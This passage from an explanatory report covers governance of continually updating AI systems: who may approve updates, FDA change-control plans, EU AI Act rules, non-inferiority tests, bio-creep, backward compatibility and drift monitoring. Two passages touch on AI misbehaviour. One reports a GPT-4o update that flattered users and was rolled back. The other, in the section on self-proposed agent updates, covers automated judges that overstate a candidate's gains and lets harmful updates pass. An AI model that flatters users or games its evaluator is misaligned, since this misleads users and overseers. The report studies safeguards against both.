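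Delay is a bigger problem over months than it was in the laboratory. A decoder that updates every 18 seconds works from recent data, while a developer may train on conversations that are weeks old. In the gain example, let a = 0.45 and b = 0.05. With no delay, these step sizes add up to 0.5 and remove a small error in one update. If the user still reacts at once but the decoder responds to the error from two updates earlier, the error alternates between positive and negative in growing swings, because the user has already corrected part of it when the decoder responds. This is another reason to train on reactions to the current version, besides the one Composer's developers give for the coding agent's five-hour cycle.

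A product developer who runs one A/B test after another, each time keeping the version with the better engagement figures, is searching in much the same way as the program that steered participants in Chasnov and colleagues' third experiment. The earlier example of calm and angry news summaries showed how such a test can favour a version that changes its readers. How much users lose depends on how far their interests differ from the figure the developer is trying to raise. Real product tests are noisier than the experiment's bar on a screen, and dissatisfied customers can leave, whereas the participants were paid a fixed $2 for about 12 minutes.

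Other features of the cursor experiments have no equivalent in chat. The experimenters had set the target, so Madduri's decoder could calculate the right answer for every moment of the last 20 seconds. A chat assistant has no set target and has only users' reactions, such as the hearts on Meta AI's responses, which are rare and sometimes misleading. The user's goals can also change, so the point at which the user and model would settle may move.

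Each participant also had her own decoder. Memory and personal adapters are similar because they are specific to one user, whereas shared weights are not. When a developer retrains one model on the reactions of millions of people, a single user's habits have almost no effect on the next version, but that version may have a large effect on her, so she has to do most of the adapting. Users as a group and the model can still change each other if many users respond to an update in the same way, for example by writing longer prompts, and the developer then trains on those prompts.

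We can't use the finding that a decoder should keep three-quarters of its old values every 18 seconds to decide whether an assistant should change weekly or monthly. The principle that the model's rate of updating has to suit the user's rate of learning might still apply. People can learn a cursor in minutes, but a programmer may need months to find out which tasks her assistant does badly, so a monthly update could be fast for her. Neither cursor experiment provides an estimate of how quickly users learn in such a case.

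A user and a model can adapt to each other for long periods without bad results. The review by Madduri and colleagues describes brain interfaces in which an adapting decoder kept performance consistent across months, while users still formed stable patterns of neural activity that they could recall quickly each day. However, those decoders had a clear task to restore, and researchers could check every day whether people could still do it.

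François Bourquin, an AI specialist whom Orange interviewed about the study, applies its lesson to programmers whose assistants write code faster than they can read it. But the study varied how fast the model adapts, which is separate from how fast it produces output. In both of Madduri's conditions, the cursor responded to the muscles equally quickly, and only the size of the decoder's updates differed. An assistant whose weights never change can still produce more code than anyone can review, so slowing a model's updates would not solve the programmers' problem.

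## Who may decide that an update goes live?

In Madduri's cursor experiment, the researcher chose the decoder's learning rate, and the software then changed the decoder about every 18 seconds. Nobody inspected the new numbers before they took effect, and a participant who preferred the old ones could not keep them. Update authority can be split into five separate powers:

- Proposing a change means producing a new version or asking for one.
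- Approving it means judging that it is good enough to use.
- Deploying it means putting it into use, including choosing when and for whom.
- Refusing it means keeping the existing version when others move to the new one.
- Reversing it means withdrawing the new version and restoring an earlier one.

Someone can hold one of these powers without the others. OpenAI's expert testers reported unease about the GPT-4o update, but the company had the power to approve it and launched it anyway. Deployment can also begin before approval, as in an A/B test, where a developer deploys a version to some users to decide whether to approve it for the rest.

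### The possible holders

A model's learning rule, the procedure by which it adjusts itself, can generate and deploy updates without human involvement. If a model updates every 18 seconds, a person approving each update would have to make 200 decisions an hour. People can realistically approve only the rule and the limits on it, so whoever sets those has authority over updates they never see.

The developer usually holds most of the powers over shared weights because it trains each new version and runs the computers that serve it. Cursor, for example, runs automated checks on each new version of Composer before releasing it. But the developer also chooses the reward, the tests and the pass mark, so a mistaken idea of what makes a good assistant can affect all three.

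A hospital or employer that buys an assistant has authority over the parts it can configure. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, gives the example of a retailer that uses a vendor's system to rank job applicants. The retailer's human-resources department uses the vendor's settings to change how much each criterion counts and to lower the cut-off for the shortlist. Different people may get interviews as a result, although nobody has changed the code or the training data.

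Professionals can usually overrule an assistant's output, but this doesn't let them refuse an update. A doctor may ignore a risk score for one patient, but she can't keep using last month's model if the hospital has replaced it. A person using a chat assistant at home often has more say over its memory, but little over its weights. Regulators decide in advance which changes a company may make and rarely review individual updates, though they can act against a product that breaks the rules.

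The table compares three cases. The last column covers the case where the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised a plan that lets the manufacturer make agreed changes without applying again.

| Power | Chat assistant (ChatGPT) | Coding assistant (Composer) | Medical device with a US change plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | OpenAI for weights; the user or a background process for memory | Cursor, by training on programmers' reactions | Manufacturer, within the plan |
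| Approve | OpenAI for weights; often nobody for a single memory | Cursor, using automated tests | FDA for the plan; manufacturer for each version |
| Deploy | OpenAI for weights; software for memory | Cursor, as often as every five hours | Manufacturer, hospital staff or software, as the plan specifies |
| Refuse | User for memory; for weights, only by switching to another model | Programmer, only by switching to another model | Hospital or user, if the manufacturer offers an opt-out |
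| Reverse | OpenAI for weights; user for some memories | Cursor, if it has kept the earlier weights | Manufacturer, if it can restore the previous version |

### Approving changes before anyone makes them

A manufacturer in the United States normally needs the FDA's permission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A model that improves every month could therefore need a new application every month. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. FDA officials stressed that plans are optional in *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for industry.

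The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and recommends that a plan cover three things. The version it replaced, FDA (2024), explains them in detail:

1. The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes and says how often the manufacturer expects to make them.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The manufacturer fixes the pass marks in advance, keeps the test data away from the people developing the model, and compares each new version with both the original device and the latest one. If a version fails because of the change itself, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release it.
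3. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, the effect of one change on another, and the effect of making them all.

As Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, some changes still require a new application. A plan can't alter a device's intended use. In one of the FDA's hypothetical cases, software helps doctors assess skin lesions, and its plan allows new smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum standard. That plan doesn't cover a heat-sensing camera or a version that advises patients directly.

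An update can fall outside a model's plan even when it improves the model. In another of the FDA's cases, a manufacturer retrains an intensive-care alarm and finds that it can now predict a patient's deterioration before it starts. The alarm is no worse at its original task, but the manufacturer needs a new application before it can claim the new ability.

A manufacturer also has to make each change in the way its authorised plan specifies. In a hypothetical example, the plan for a ventilator model allows retraining, but the manufacturer checks the new version against a different standard from the one specified, so it has to apply again. Departing from an authorised plan generally makes a device "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA may even seize it.

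A plan must also say who or what makes each change. A change is automatic if software puts it into use and manual if a person has to act or decide. It is global if every device gets the same change and local if the change depends on the site or the patient. The manufacturer has to justify local differences. Automatic changes, which the FDA also calls continuous learning, can be included in a plan, but the FDA considers them more complex and suggests that manufacturers define boundaries for them and discuss them with the agency before applying.

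### A self-adjusting decoder under a plan

Suppose a company sells a muscle-controlled cursor to people who can't use their hands. Every night, the software refits each user's decoder to that day's signals, so the changes are automatic and local.

The description of modifications might allow the software to refit the decoder but not to use a new kind of sensor. It might also limit any change in the decoder's gain to 10 per cent a night. Eight increases of 10 per cent would multiply the gain by 1.1⁸, or about 2.14, so the company also requires the gain to stay between half and twice its value when a clinician last fitted the device. If the gain rose by 10 per cent every night, the software would have to stop on the eighth night, and a clinician could then examine the user and the decoder together.

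The company's protocol could test each new decoder on recordings held back from the refit, but recordings can't show how the user will react to it. The FDA asks manufacturers whether tests on stored data are enough or whether the user needs to interact with the device. In this case she does need to, so the company adds a short tracking task each morning and a button that restores the previous day's decoder. She can then refuse an update, an option the FDA asks about but doesn't require.

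The impact assessment should cover the possibility that the cursor stays accurate because its user is working harder, a fault the tracking task could miss. If the company later wanted to use the same muscle signals to steer a wheelchair, it would need to submit a new application.

It is unclear whether the FDA has authorised a plan for a device that retrains itself. In all six of the agency's published examples, the manufacturer makes the change, even when the change tunes a ventilator model to individual sites. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* describes two real plans. One covers Apple's software for detecting irregular heart rhythms and defines a "region of potential changes" to its algorithms. The other lets Beacon Biosignals modify the model and signal processing in SleepStageML, which identifies sleep stages from recordings of brain activity. The FDA cleared SleepStageML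 in December 2023. Neither description indicates that the device adapts by itself during use.

Change plans may extend beyond AI to every kind of medical device. The FDA issued draft guidance on such plans in August 2024, and HLC's *AI as health care* lists finalising the guidance among the agency's priorities for 2026.

### The European rules on continued learning

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and software that screens job applicants. Before selling such a system, its provider (usually the developer) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets those requirements.

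Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The modified system counts as new and needs a new assessment, even if the same organisation continues to use it (myctrl.tools, *Article 43.4*).

Anyone who makes a substantial modification also becomes the provider and takes on all the provider's duties. In CERRE's example, the retailer would probably become the provider if it started using the ranking system to choose employees for promotion and added a tool that analyses video recordings of candidates.

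Under Article 43(4), a change to a high-risk system that continues to learn is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and recorded it in the technical documentation. The Act's preamble (European Commission, *Recital 128*) adds that the provider must have assessed the change as part of the conformity assessment. The exception therefore works much like an FDA plan, because approval applies to the limits on updating instead of to each update.

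A provider can gain more freedom by describing future changes broadly at the start. CERRE points out that this choice determines how much reassessment other companies must do later. The FDA discourages broad plans by recommending that they contain a few specific changes. In Europe, it was still unclear in June 2026 what counts as a substantial modification, and the Commission's AI Office was preparing guidelines. CERRE asks, for example, whether it would count if a retailer retrained its system on the latest year of applications, which could change the system's accuracy for different demographic groups, or if the vendor replaced the underlying language model.

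Under Article 15(4), as adopted in 2024, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also take measures against any such feedback loops. The sepsis model is a clear example of such a loop, because its warnings distorted the records it later learned from. A decoder that gradually makes its user work harder is a less clear example, since its outputs may be accurate throughout.

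Companies do not have to meet these high-risk requirements yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

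A general chat assistant is not normally a high-risk system, but a company that builds a tool on it to rank CVs becomes the provider of a high-risk system. CERRE finds the company's position less clear if staff only use the assistant to summarise CVs. General chat assistants also have no initial conformity assessment to compare later versions against. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has proposed two ways to help judge whether a modified general-purpose model has become a new one. Assessors could compare the abilities or answers of the original and modified models directly, or use indirect measures based on how the developer altered the model. Neither method clearly covers an assistant that changes only through its memory, because the model stays the same.

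It is also unclear when a test counts as a deployment. The Act exempts research and testing before a product's release, but not testing in real-world conditions. High-risk systems have a regulated route for such tests, but CERRE finds no equivalent for general-purpose models. An ordinary A/B test could trigger the Act's full obligations under a strict reading, while a lenient reading could let a company change what thousands of people receive and call it research. Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in the answer, are among the companies that supported or contributed to the series that includes CERRE's paper, though CERRE says its research is independent.

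### Giving the decision to users

Users bear much of the burden of an update, since they have to relearn where the assistant makes mistakes. They may also notice changes that the developer can't measure, such as when a muscle-controlled cursor feels more tiring to use.

Asking for consent works best when changes are rare. With an update every five hours, a programmer would get about five requests a day and would probably stop reading them. She could instead approve a range of changes in advance, as a regulator does with a plan, and be asked only about changes outside that range. For example, an assistant might remember which programming language she uses without asking, but need her permission to store anything about her health.

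Letting users choose a version is practical for a personal adapter, because the developer can keep an old copy without affecting anyone else. It is harder for shared weights. A new set every five hours adds up to 144 versions in 30 days, and keeping them all running and secure would be expensive. The developer could instead offer a stable version alongside one that changes quickly. This would let users choose how quickly their model changes, but they would still have no say in what either version learned.

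The assistant's memory is the easiest part for a user to control, since deleting a note about her doesn't change a stranger's assistant. But she can correct only what the assistant shows her, and if she shares the memory with colleagues, her corrections change the answers they get too.

The more serious objection is that people may approve of drift that harms them, as the first users of the flattering GPT-4o seemed to do. Asking them how an assistant has affected them might not help much, because Glickman and Sharot's participants misjudged how AI had affected them. Consent also becomes weaker evidence over time if the assistant has changed what its user likes.

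Refusing an update may also harm people other than the user. If a doctor keeps an old version of an alarm because she is used to it, her patients are exposed to faults the update would have fixed, and they have no say in her decision.

### Giving the decision to someone else

A developer can compare millions of conversations, so it has a better chance than any one user of finding a fault that affects only a few people, provided it looks beyond averages. It can also fix a fault quickly, as OpenAI did when it rolled back a flattering version of GPT-4o without needing each user's agreement. If users had been entitled to keep that version, the people who liked it most might well have done so.

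The same arrangement means one mistake can affect every user. A developer may also profit from engagement that doesn't benefit its users. A regulator doesn't share that motive, but it has to judge a plan before most users have experienced the changes the plan allows.

Both of them may miss how an update works in a particular place. CERRE describes a hospital that uses several AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set its alarm thresholds when it monitors patients afterwards, with looser thresholds for low-risk patients. The first vendor then recalibrates its model under a plan it had declared in advance, which makes the estimates more accurate for older people. If some patients move from high to low risk as a result, the ward's alarms become less sensitive for them, although nobody has changed the monitoring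 system. Each vendor may have followed its own rules, and only the hospital can test the systems together.

These objections count against giving all five powers to one holder. Users have the strongest claim over memory and personal adapters, which mostly affect them, but somebody has to approve shared weights on behalf of everyone. The hospital case supports letting the organisation delay an update until it has tested its own systems together.

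More people can be given the power to stop an update than to approve one, because a mistaken stop usually leaves a working version in place. But if the electrodes on a user's arm have slipped, the old decoder may no longer move the cursor properly, and blocking the update could leave her unable to use the computer.

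## What should an update have to prove first?

Whoever approves an update needs a rule for deciding whether the new version is good enough. Requiring it to perform better than the old one would block many useful updates, such as those that only make the model cheaper to run or able to work with a new sensor. Medical researchers have the same problem when a new drug works about as well as the standard one but has fewer side effects. They use a non-inferiority test to check whether the new drug is worse by more than a small amount.

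In a non-inferiority test, the margin is the largest acceptable loss of performance. The researcher estimates the difference between the two versions and puts a confidence interval around it. The new version passes only if the interval excludes any loss as large as the margin. Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points of accuracy and the new version scores 0.5 points lower. It passes if the interval runs from −1.6 to +0.6, but fails if the interval runs from −3.1 to +2.1, because the data are then compatible with a loss of 3 points.

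A small test therefore counts against the new version, whereas in an ordinary test for a difference a small sample helps it, because the developer will usually find nothing significant. Cursor releases a new version of Composer if nothing has become significantly worse. If "significantly" is meant statistically, this rule could allow sizeable losses. On a benchmark of 400 tasks with a success rate near 60 per cent, two independent runs would have to differ by about 7 points for the difference to be significant. A version exactly as good as the old one would need about 4,600 tasks to have even a 50 per cent chance of passing a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin.

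### Small losses that add up

Even a strict test can miss a large total loss if the developer compares each update only with the one before it. Suppose the margin is 2 points, each of ten updates loses 1 point, and the tests are large enough to measure these losses almost perfectly. Every update passes, and together they lose 10 points. If the developer compares each update with a fixed reference version instead, the first two pass and the third fails because it is 3 points down. Statisticians who study drug trials call this build-up of small accepted losses bio-creep.

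In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) argue that software is more exposed to bio-creep than drugs are, because a company can change it quickly and easily. They simulated a diagnostic model and measured its sensitivity (the share of ill people it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). A new version was acceptable if it was better on at least one measure and no more than 5 points worse on the other.

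Requiring each update to improve at least one measure does not prevent bio-creep. One update can lose 2.5 points of sensitivity and gain 1.25 of specificity, and the next can lose 2.5 points of specificity and gain 1.25 of sensitivity. Each update is acceptable, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points.

The simplest policies that Feng and colleagues compared were to keep the first version for ever and to approve everything. Under a policy called Baseline, each candidate had to be acceptable compared with the first version, and under Reset, compared with the latest one. They designed two more policies to limit mistakes:

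- BAC, named after the bad approval count, compares a candidate with every version approved so far, from the oldest to the newest, and stops at the first failure. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window, set in the simulations at 0.2 over 15 time steps. Each candidate's tests use up part of that allowance, which becomes available again once they leave the window. Spread evenly, 0.2 gives each of 15 candidates an error rate of about 0.013, so a candidate needs stronger evidence than under Reset, which allows 0.05.
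- BABR, named after the bad approval and benchmark ratios, enlarges the allowance when a new version proves better than the last benchmark on both measures. It rewards benchmarks instead of approvals because a company could collect approvals by switching back and forth between two versions that are each acceptable compared with the other.

The table gives the model's sensitivity in four of the simulations, averaged over 50 runs. The first two columns give the sensitivity of the version in use at the end, and the last two give the average over the whole period, which is lower when good updates arrive late.

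| Policy | Proposals slowly get worse (final) | Proposals rise and fall (final) | Retraining on growing data (average) | Large improvements (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 92.2% | 79.0% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% | 77.9% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.3% |
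| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.7% |

Reset allowed bio-creep when the proposals alternated small gains with larger losses. Baseline prevented it in that case, but it compared candidates only with the first version. When proposals rose and fell in quality, a model that had improved well beyond that version could therefore lose most of its improvement and still be acceptable. BAC and BABR protect both the starting level and later gains, because a candidate must be acceptable compared with the best earlier version as well as the first.

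The drawback of BAC was mostly delay. When the manufacturer retrained on growing data, about 3 versions went into use on average under BAC, compared with 39 when everything was approved. Sensitivity at the end was still almost the same (95.2 and 95.8 per cent), because small improvements accumulated until one candidate was clearly better. But average sensitivity over the period was almost 10 points lower under BAC, and in a real hospital this would affect the patients treated during the delay.

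Feng and colleagues accept that neither policy can limit errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

### When the data keep changing

BAC and BABR also assume that the patients and their data stay much the same. In another simulation, versions that looked better in testing became worse later. BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63.3 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent for keeping the first version.

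Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, tried to learn the approval policy. The method runs several policies side by side, from very cautious to very permissive, and gives each a weight. After every batch of new data, it multiplies each weight by e^(−λ × loss), where λ sets how strongly losses change the weights, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If two policies start at 50 per cent each, λ is 1.6, and their losses are 0.1 and 0.3, the policy with the lower loss rises to 58 per cent. The deployed model blends the versions that the policies select.

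The model may also abstain and leave the decision to the doctor, which counts as a fixed loss. With this option, the average loss is guaranteed not to exceed the loss for abstaining by more than a chosen margin, provided that the data do not change too much between batches.

No fixed policy was best in all four simulations. Repeated statistical testing did well with stable data but badly when the population shifted each time the tests approved a new model. Feng allows for such shifts partly because doctors can gain or lose trust in a model and change how they work. When the learning method had 12 policies to choose from, it matched or beat the best fixed policy in every simulation.

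The effects were smaller on real records. In ten years of intensive-care data from a Boston hospital, an unchanged model's loss in predicting deaths rose from 0.08 to 0.10. The learning method and repeated testing both kept the average loss near 0.08, while approving every retrained model did slightly better, at 0.075. Nobody could have known in advance that approving everything would be safe, which is the best argument for accepting a slightly higher loss in exchange for protection against bad updates.

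The method requires the correct outcome for every case in the monitoring data, and it assumes that abstaining is acceptable. A doctor can usually manage without a risk score for one patient, but a person who depends on a muscle-controlled cursor can't use her computer while the decoder abstains.

### Updates that an agent proposes for itself

The agents that rewrite their own notes and tools pose a further problem, because a change to an agent's style can also affect how well an automated judge scores it. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a procedure called Evidence-Governed Evolution for deciding which changes an agent may keep:

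1. Freeze the candidate, so that nobody can adjust it in response to its test results.
2. Test it on fresh cases that played no part in its design. If anyone uses the results to improve it, the improved version is a new candidate and needs new cases.
3. Require a worthwhile gain over the current version on at least one main objective, and no more than a set loss on each protected capability compared with a fixed reference version.
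4. Check fixed requirements separately, such as which tools the agent may use. A high score can't make up for failing one of these.
5. Release the candidate to a small share of users or tasks first (engineers call this a canary release), with limits decided in advance and a named authority to stop it. The candidate may not modify itself during this stage.

The statistical part allows for an evaluator that is too generous. Developers often use an automated evaluator, such as a second language model, because human judgement is expensive. The procedure has both the everyday evaluator and a more trusted reference method score a separate set of calibration cases. With scores between 0 and 1, the cautious estimate of the candidate's gain is:

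L = d − √(2 ln(1/e) / n) − [w + √(8 ln(1/c) / m)]

Here d is the average gain on n fresh cases according to the everyday evaluator, and w is the average amount by which the evaluator overstated the gain on m calibration cases. The square roots allow for sampling error, and e and c are the chances of error assigned to the two samples. The candidate passes the statistical test if L ≥ δ on at least one main objective and L ≥ −ε on every protected capability, where δ is the smallest worthwhile gain and ε is the permitted loss.

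Lonkar limits the chance of ever accepting a bad candidate by setting e and c each to 3α/(π²j²R), where α is the total risk allowed, j is the candidate's place in the sequence and R is the number of tests. These shares never total more than α, however many candidates the agent proposes.

Suppose a candidate is 0.10 worse than the current version, but the evaluator overstates its gain by 0.25, so it appears 0.15 better. With 20,000 cases in each sample, two tests and α = 0.05, the sampling allowances for the first candidate are about 0.02 and 0.04. Without calibration, L would be about 0.13, above a δ of 0.05, and the harmful update would pass. Calibration lowers L to about −0.17, so the update fails.

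Lonkar simulated this situation in 3,000 campaigns of ten candidates, each equally likely to be good or harmful. The rule without calibration accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 campaigns. About three campaigns in 3,000 would contain no harmful candidates by chance, so the rule accepted a harmful candidate in almost every campaign that had one. The calibrated rule accepted no harmful candidates. When the evaluator's overstatement was only 0.10, neither rule accepted a harmful candidate, because the error was too small to lift a bad update over the threshold.

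Calibration also blocked good updates when data were limited. With 5,000 cases in each sample, the calibrated rule accepted 53 to 76 per cent of good candidates, depending on the evaluator's bias. With 20,000 or more, it accepted all of them, although the simulated gains were large. Lonkar calculates that, for candidates that beat the threshold by 0.10, about 85,000 cases per test would be enough for the first candidate and 232,000 for the hundredth. The reference method would have to score most of those cases, which would be impractical if it relied on human judges. At one candidate every five hours, an agent would reach its hundredth in about three weeks.

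The calibration cases must also resemble the test cases. In one simulation, the evaluator overstated gains by 0.05 on the calibration cases but by 0.25 on the test cases, and the rule accepted a harmful update in all 3,000 campaigns.

A reference version eventually becomes obsolete, and replacing it could bring bio-creep back. Lonkar therefore requires a separate test of the new reference against the old one, with its own permitted loss. If a developer replaces the reference three times with a permitted loss of 1 point each time, and candidates may fall 2 points below the current reference, performance can end up at most 5 points below the original. Bio-creep can still occur, but the developer must state its maximum in advance. This limit holds only if the measure and the kind of cases stay the same throughout.

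The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and all its results come from simulated numbers. Lonkar acknowledges that nobody has tested the procedure on a real agent. Separating the people or software that propose a change from those that test it still seems sensible, but the paper can't show that the full procedure is worth the resources it requires.

### Keeping the old successes

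A model's average accuracy can stay the same or rise while it starts to fail on cases it used to get right. Those failures matter more when a person has learned to trust the model on those cases. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) borrowed the term "backward compatibility" from software engineering, where it means that an update still works with older programs. Their compatibility score is the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right.

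Suppose an update raises accuracy from 80 to 90 cases in 100, but the new model gets 8 cases wrong that the old one got right. It still gets 72 of the original 80 right, so its compatibility is 90 per cent. It makes 10 errors instead of 20, but its user has no reason to expect 8 of them, because the old model handled those cases correctly.

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect with paid online workers, who played a game in which they had to spot defective boxes. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each box and was right 80 per cent of the time. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Players could instead have the correct answer worked out for them, which earned nothing. Someone who always accepted would break even on average, so players had to learn when Marvin was wrong to make money. It might, for example, fail on every blue square.

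Halfway through the 150 rounds, some players received an update that raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 per cent. When the new errors were a subset of the old ones, such as small blue squares only, these players did better than those who received no update. When the update introduced errors in new places, they did worse, even though Marvin was more accurate. The payoffs help explain this result, because a player who knew exactly when to distrust the old Marvin earned 3.2 cents a round on average, while one who trusted the new Marvin every time would earn only 1 cent.

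Much of the harm was temporary, because performance stabilised again as players learned the new pattern. The game also used a heavy penalty and a simple rule for Marvin's errors. Real assistants fail in less predictable ways, so users may have less precise knowledge to lose but may also take longer to replace it.

Ordinary retraining does not ensure compatibility. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples to predict reoffending, loan defaults or deaths in hospital, then trained new ones on 5,000. All the new models were better overall, but compatibility ranged from 40 to 76 per cent. To raise it, they added a penalty for new errors, which gives more weight in training to examples the old model got right. With a penalty weight of 1, a mistake on such an example counts double. Developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but pushing it close to 100 per cent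 made the models noticeably worse.

### Lost answers in language models

Language model researchers usually measure the same thing in reverse, by counting negative flips, which are cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define the negative flip rate as the share of old successes lost, which is 10 per cent in the example above.

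Sheng and Lu studied updates to small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 gave the expected answer, the blue whale, but its successor, Qwen3, answered the howler monkey. On one set of programming problems, the old models solved between 43 and 125, and each updated model failed between 10 and 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved.

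They also looked for a warning sign that could identify such cases when the right answer isn't known. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions. On harder mathematics and code, adding a measure of how differently the two versions rated the same text helped more often. No sign worked for every task and update. As a demonstration, they sent the riskiest requests back to the old model. This can preserve what the old model got right, but it requires keeping both versions running.

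The share of correct answers that an update loses can depend on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini lost 28.0 per cent of the earlier correct judgements with one prompt and 11.5 per cent with another. For nearly all the other model families, the second prompt was less stable. Developers therefore can't assume that an update tested with their own prompts will be equally safe with a customer's.

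An assistant can also lose correct answers when its language model stays the same. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures how answers to individual questions change when a developer replaces the retriever, the component that finds documents for the model to use. It also describes a method for updating the model itself, proposed by Schumann and colleagues in 2024, which blends the old and new weights so that fewer correct answers become wrong while the update's gains are kept. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) studies a model learning to decline unanswerable questions about images. The paper's method sets the threshold for declining to limit how many previously correct answers the model now withholds.

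Most of this work relies on questions with a known right answer, but requests for advice about a career or a family dispute rarely have one. A perfect compatibility score would also sometimes be undesirable. If users rated the old GPT-4o's flattery as correct, an update that removed it would look like a regression.

### Testing on people who learned the old version

All these tests compare two versions on the same cases, which is fair only if the cases would have been the same under either version. With coupled change they often would have differed, because the user's behaviour is partly a response to the old version.

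This can make a new version look worse than it is. In the earlier cursor example, a decoder with the original gain would fail a test on the user's recorded signals, because she had halved her effort to suit a higher gain. With practice, she might control it just as well. Bansal and colleagues' players also did worst soon after an incompatible update, so a short trial would have overstated the lasting harm to their performance.

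Old data can also make a new version look more accurate than it would be in use. Suppose the sepsis model described earlier flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without early antibiotics. The antibiotics prevent 30 of those cases, so the records show only 10. A new version that rates all 100 patients as low-risk appears to be right about 90 of them. If the hospital adopts it and stops giving these patients early antibiotics, 40 develop sepsis and the new version is right about only 60. Feng and colleagues raise a related problem with a blood test for cancer. Its results would probably change what patients and doctors do, which might make it impossible to measure the true outcome that the test should predict.

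Users' choices about what to ask can have the same effect. A programmer who has found her assistant unreliable with database code stops asking for it, so hardly any of her recent requests involve it. A new version could be even worse at database code and still pass a test based on those requests.

A fixed reference version becomes harder to compare against fairly over time. After a year of updates, few users remember how to work with the original, so it would do badly in a live comparison and almost any candidate would seem non-inferior. The developer could therefore miss bio-creep even when testing against a fixed reference.

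A randomised trial avoids some of these problems. The developer randomly assigns users to the old or new version, gives both groups time to adjust, and reports results from the first days separately from later ones. Including people who are new to both versions would help show how much of any difference comes from habit. Lonkar also recommends randomised assignment or matched groups when an update changes which tasks the agent receives. But a developer that releases a version every five hours would release more than 130 others during a four-week trial of one.

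## How is drift detected while the assistant is in use?

Long trials can't keep up with frequent updates, so much of the checking has to happen while people are using the assistant. Engineers can monitor its inputs, its outputs, the outcomes that follow, or how its users behave.

| What to monitor | Examples | What this can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Strength of a muscle signal; ages of admitted patients | Slipping electrodes, a new group of patients, a broken data feed | A change in the assistant itself |
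| Outputs | Share of patients flagged; length of replies | A sudden change after an update | Wrong answers that look like right ones |
| Outcomes | Cases of sepsis; bugs in finished code | A loss of accuracy | Errors that users repair; effects of the assistant's own warnings |
| User behaviour | Corrections, muscle effort, ignored warnings | Extra work behind steady results | Whether fewer corrections mean a better assistant or a less careful user |

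Inputs and outputs are the quickest to monitor because nobody has to know the right answer, but monitoring them can trigger alarms over harmless changes. For example, a flu outbreak changes which patients a hospital admits but may not make its sepsis score less accurate. Outcomes are better evidence of accuracy, but they often arrive late or not at all. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the shortage of reliable correct answers as a barrier to monitoring. Nobody records whether a chatbot's career advice was right, for example. User behaviour is often easy to log but hard to interpret, and ratings can favour a worse assistant, as they did with the flattering GPT-4o.

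### Adding up small errors

An error rate goes up and down by chance from week to week. Engineers who react only to an unusually bad week may miss a small rise that lasts. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the small excesses until they are too large to ignore. It comes from industrial quality control, and E. S. Page published it in 1954. Each week, the engineers calculate:

new S = the larger of 0 and (old S + excess error − k)

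The excess error is the week's error rate minus the reference version's, in percentage points. The allowance, k, is the excess the engineers are willing to overlook. The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit, h.

Suppose the assistant's error rate is 3 points above the reference every week, with k = 1 and h = 5. S grows by 3 − 1 = 2 a week, from 2 to 4 to 6, so it passes h and triggers the alarm in week three. A single week with an excess of 3 would raise S to 2, and two normal weeks would bring it back to 0. A lasting excess of 1 point or less would never trigger the alarm.

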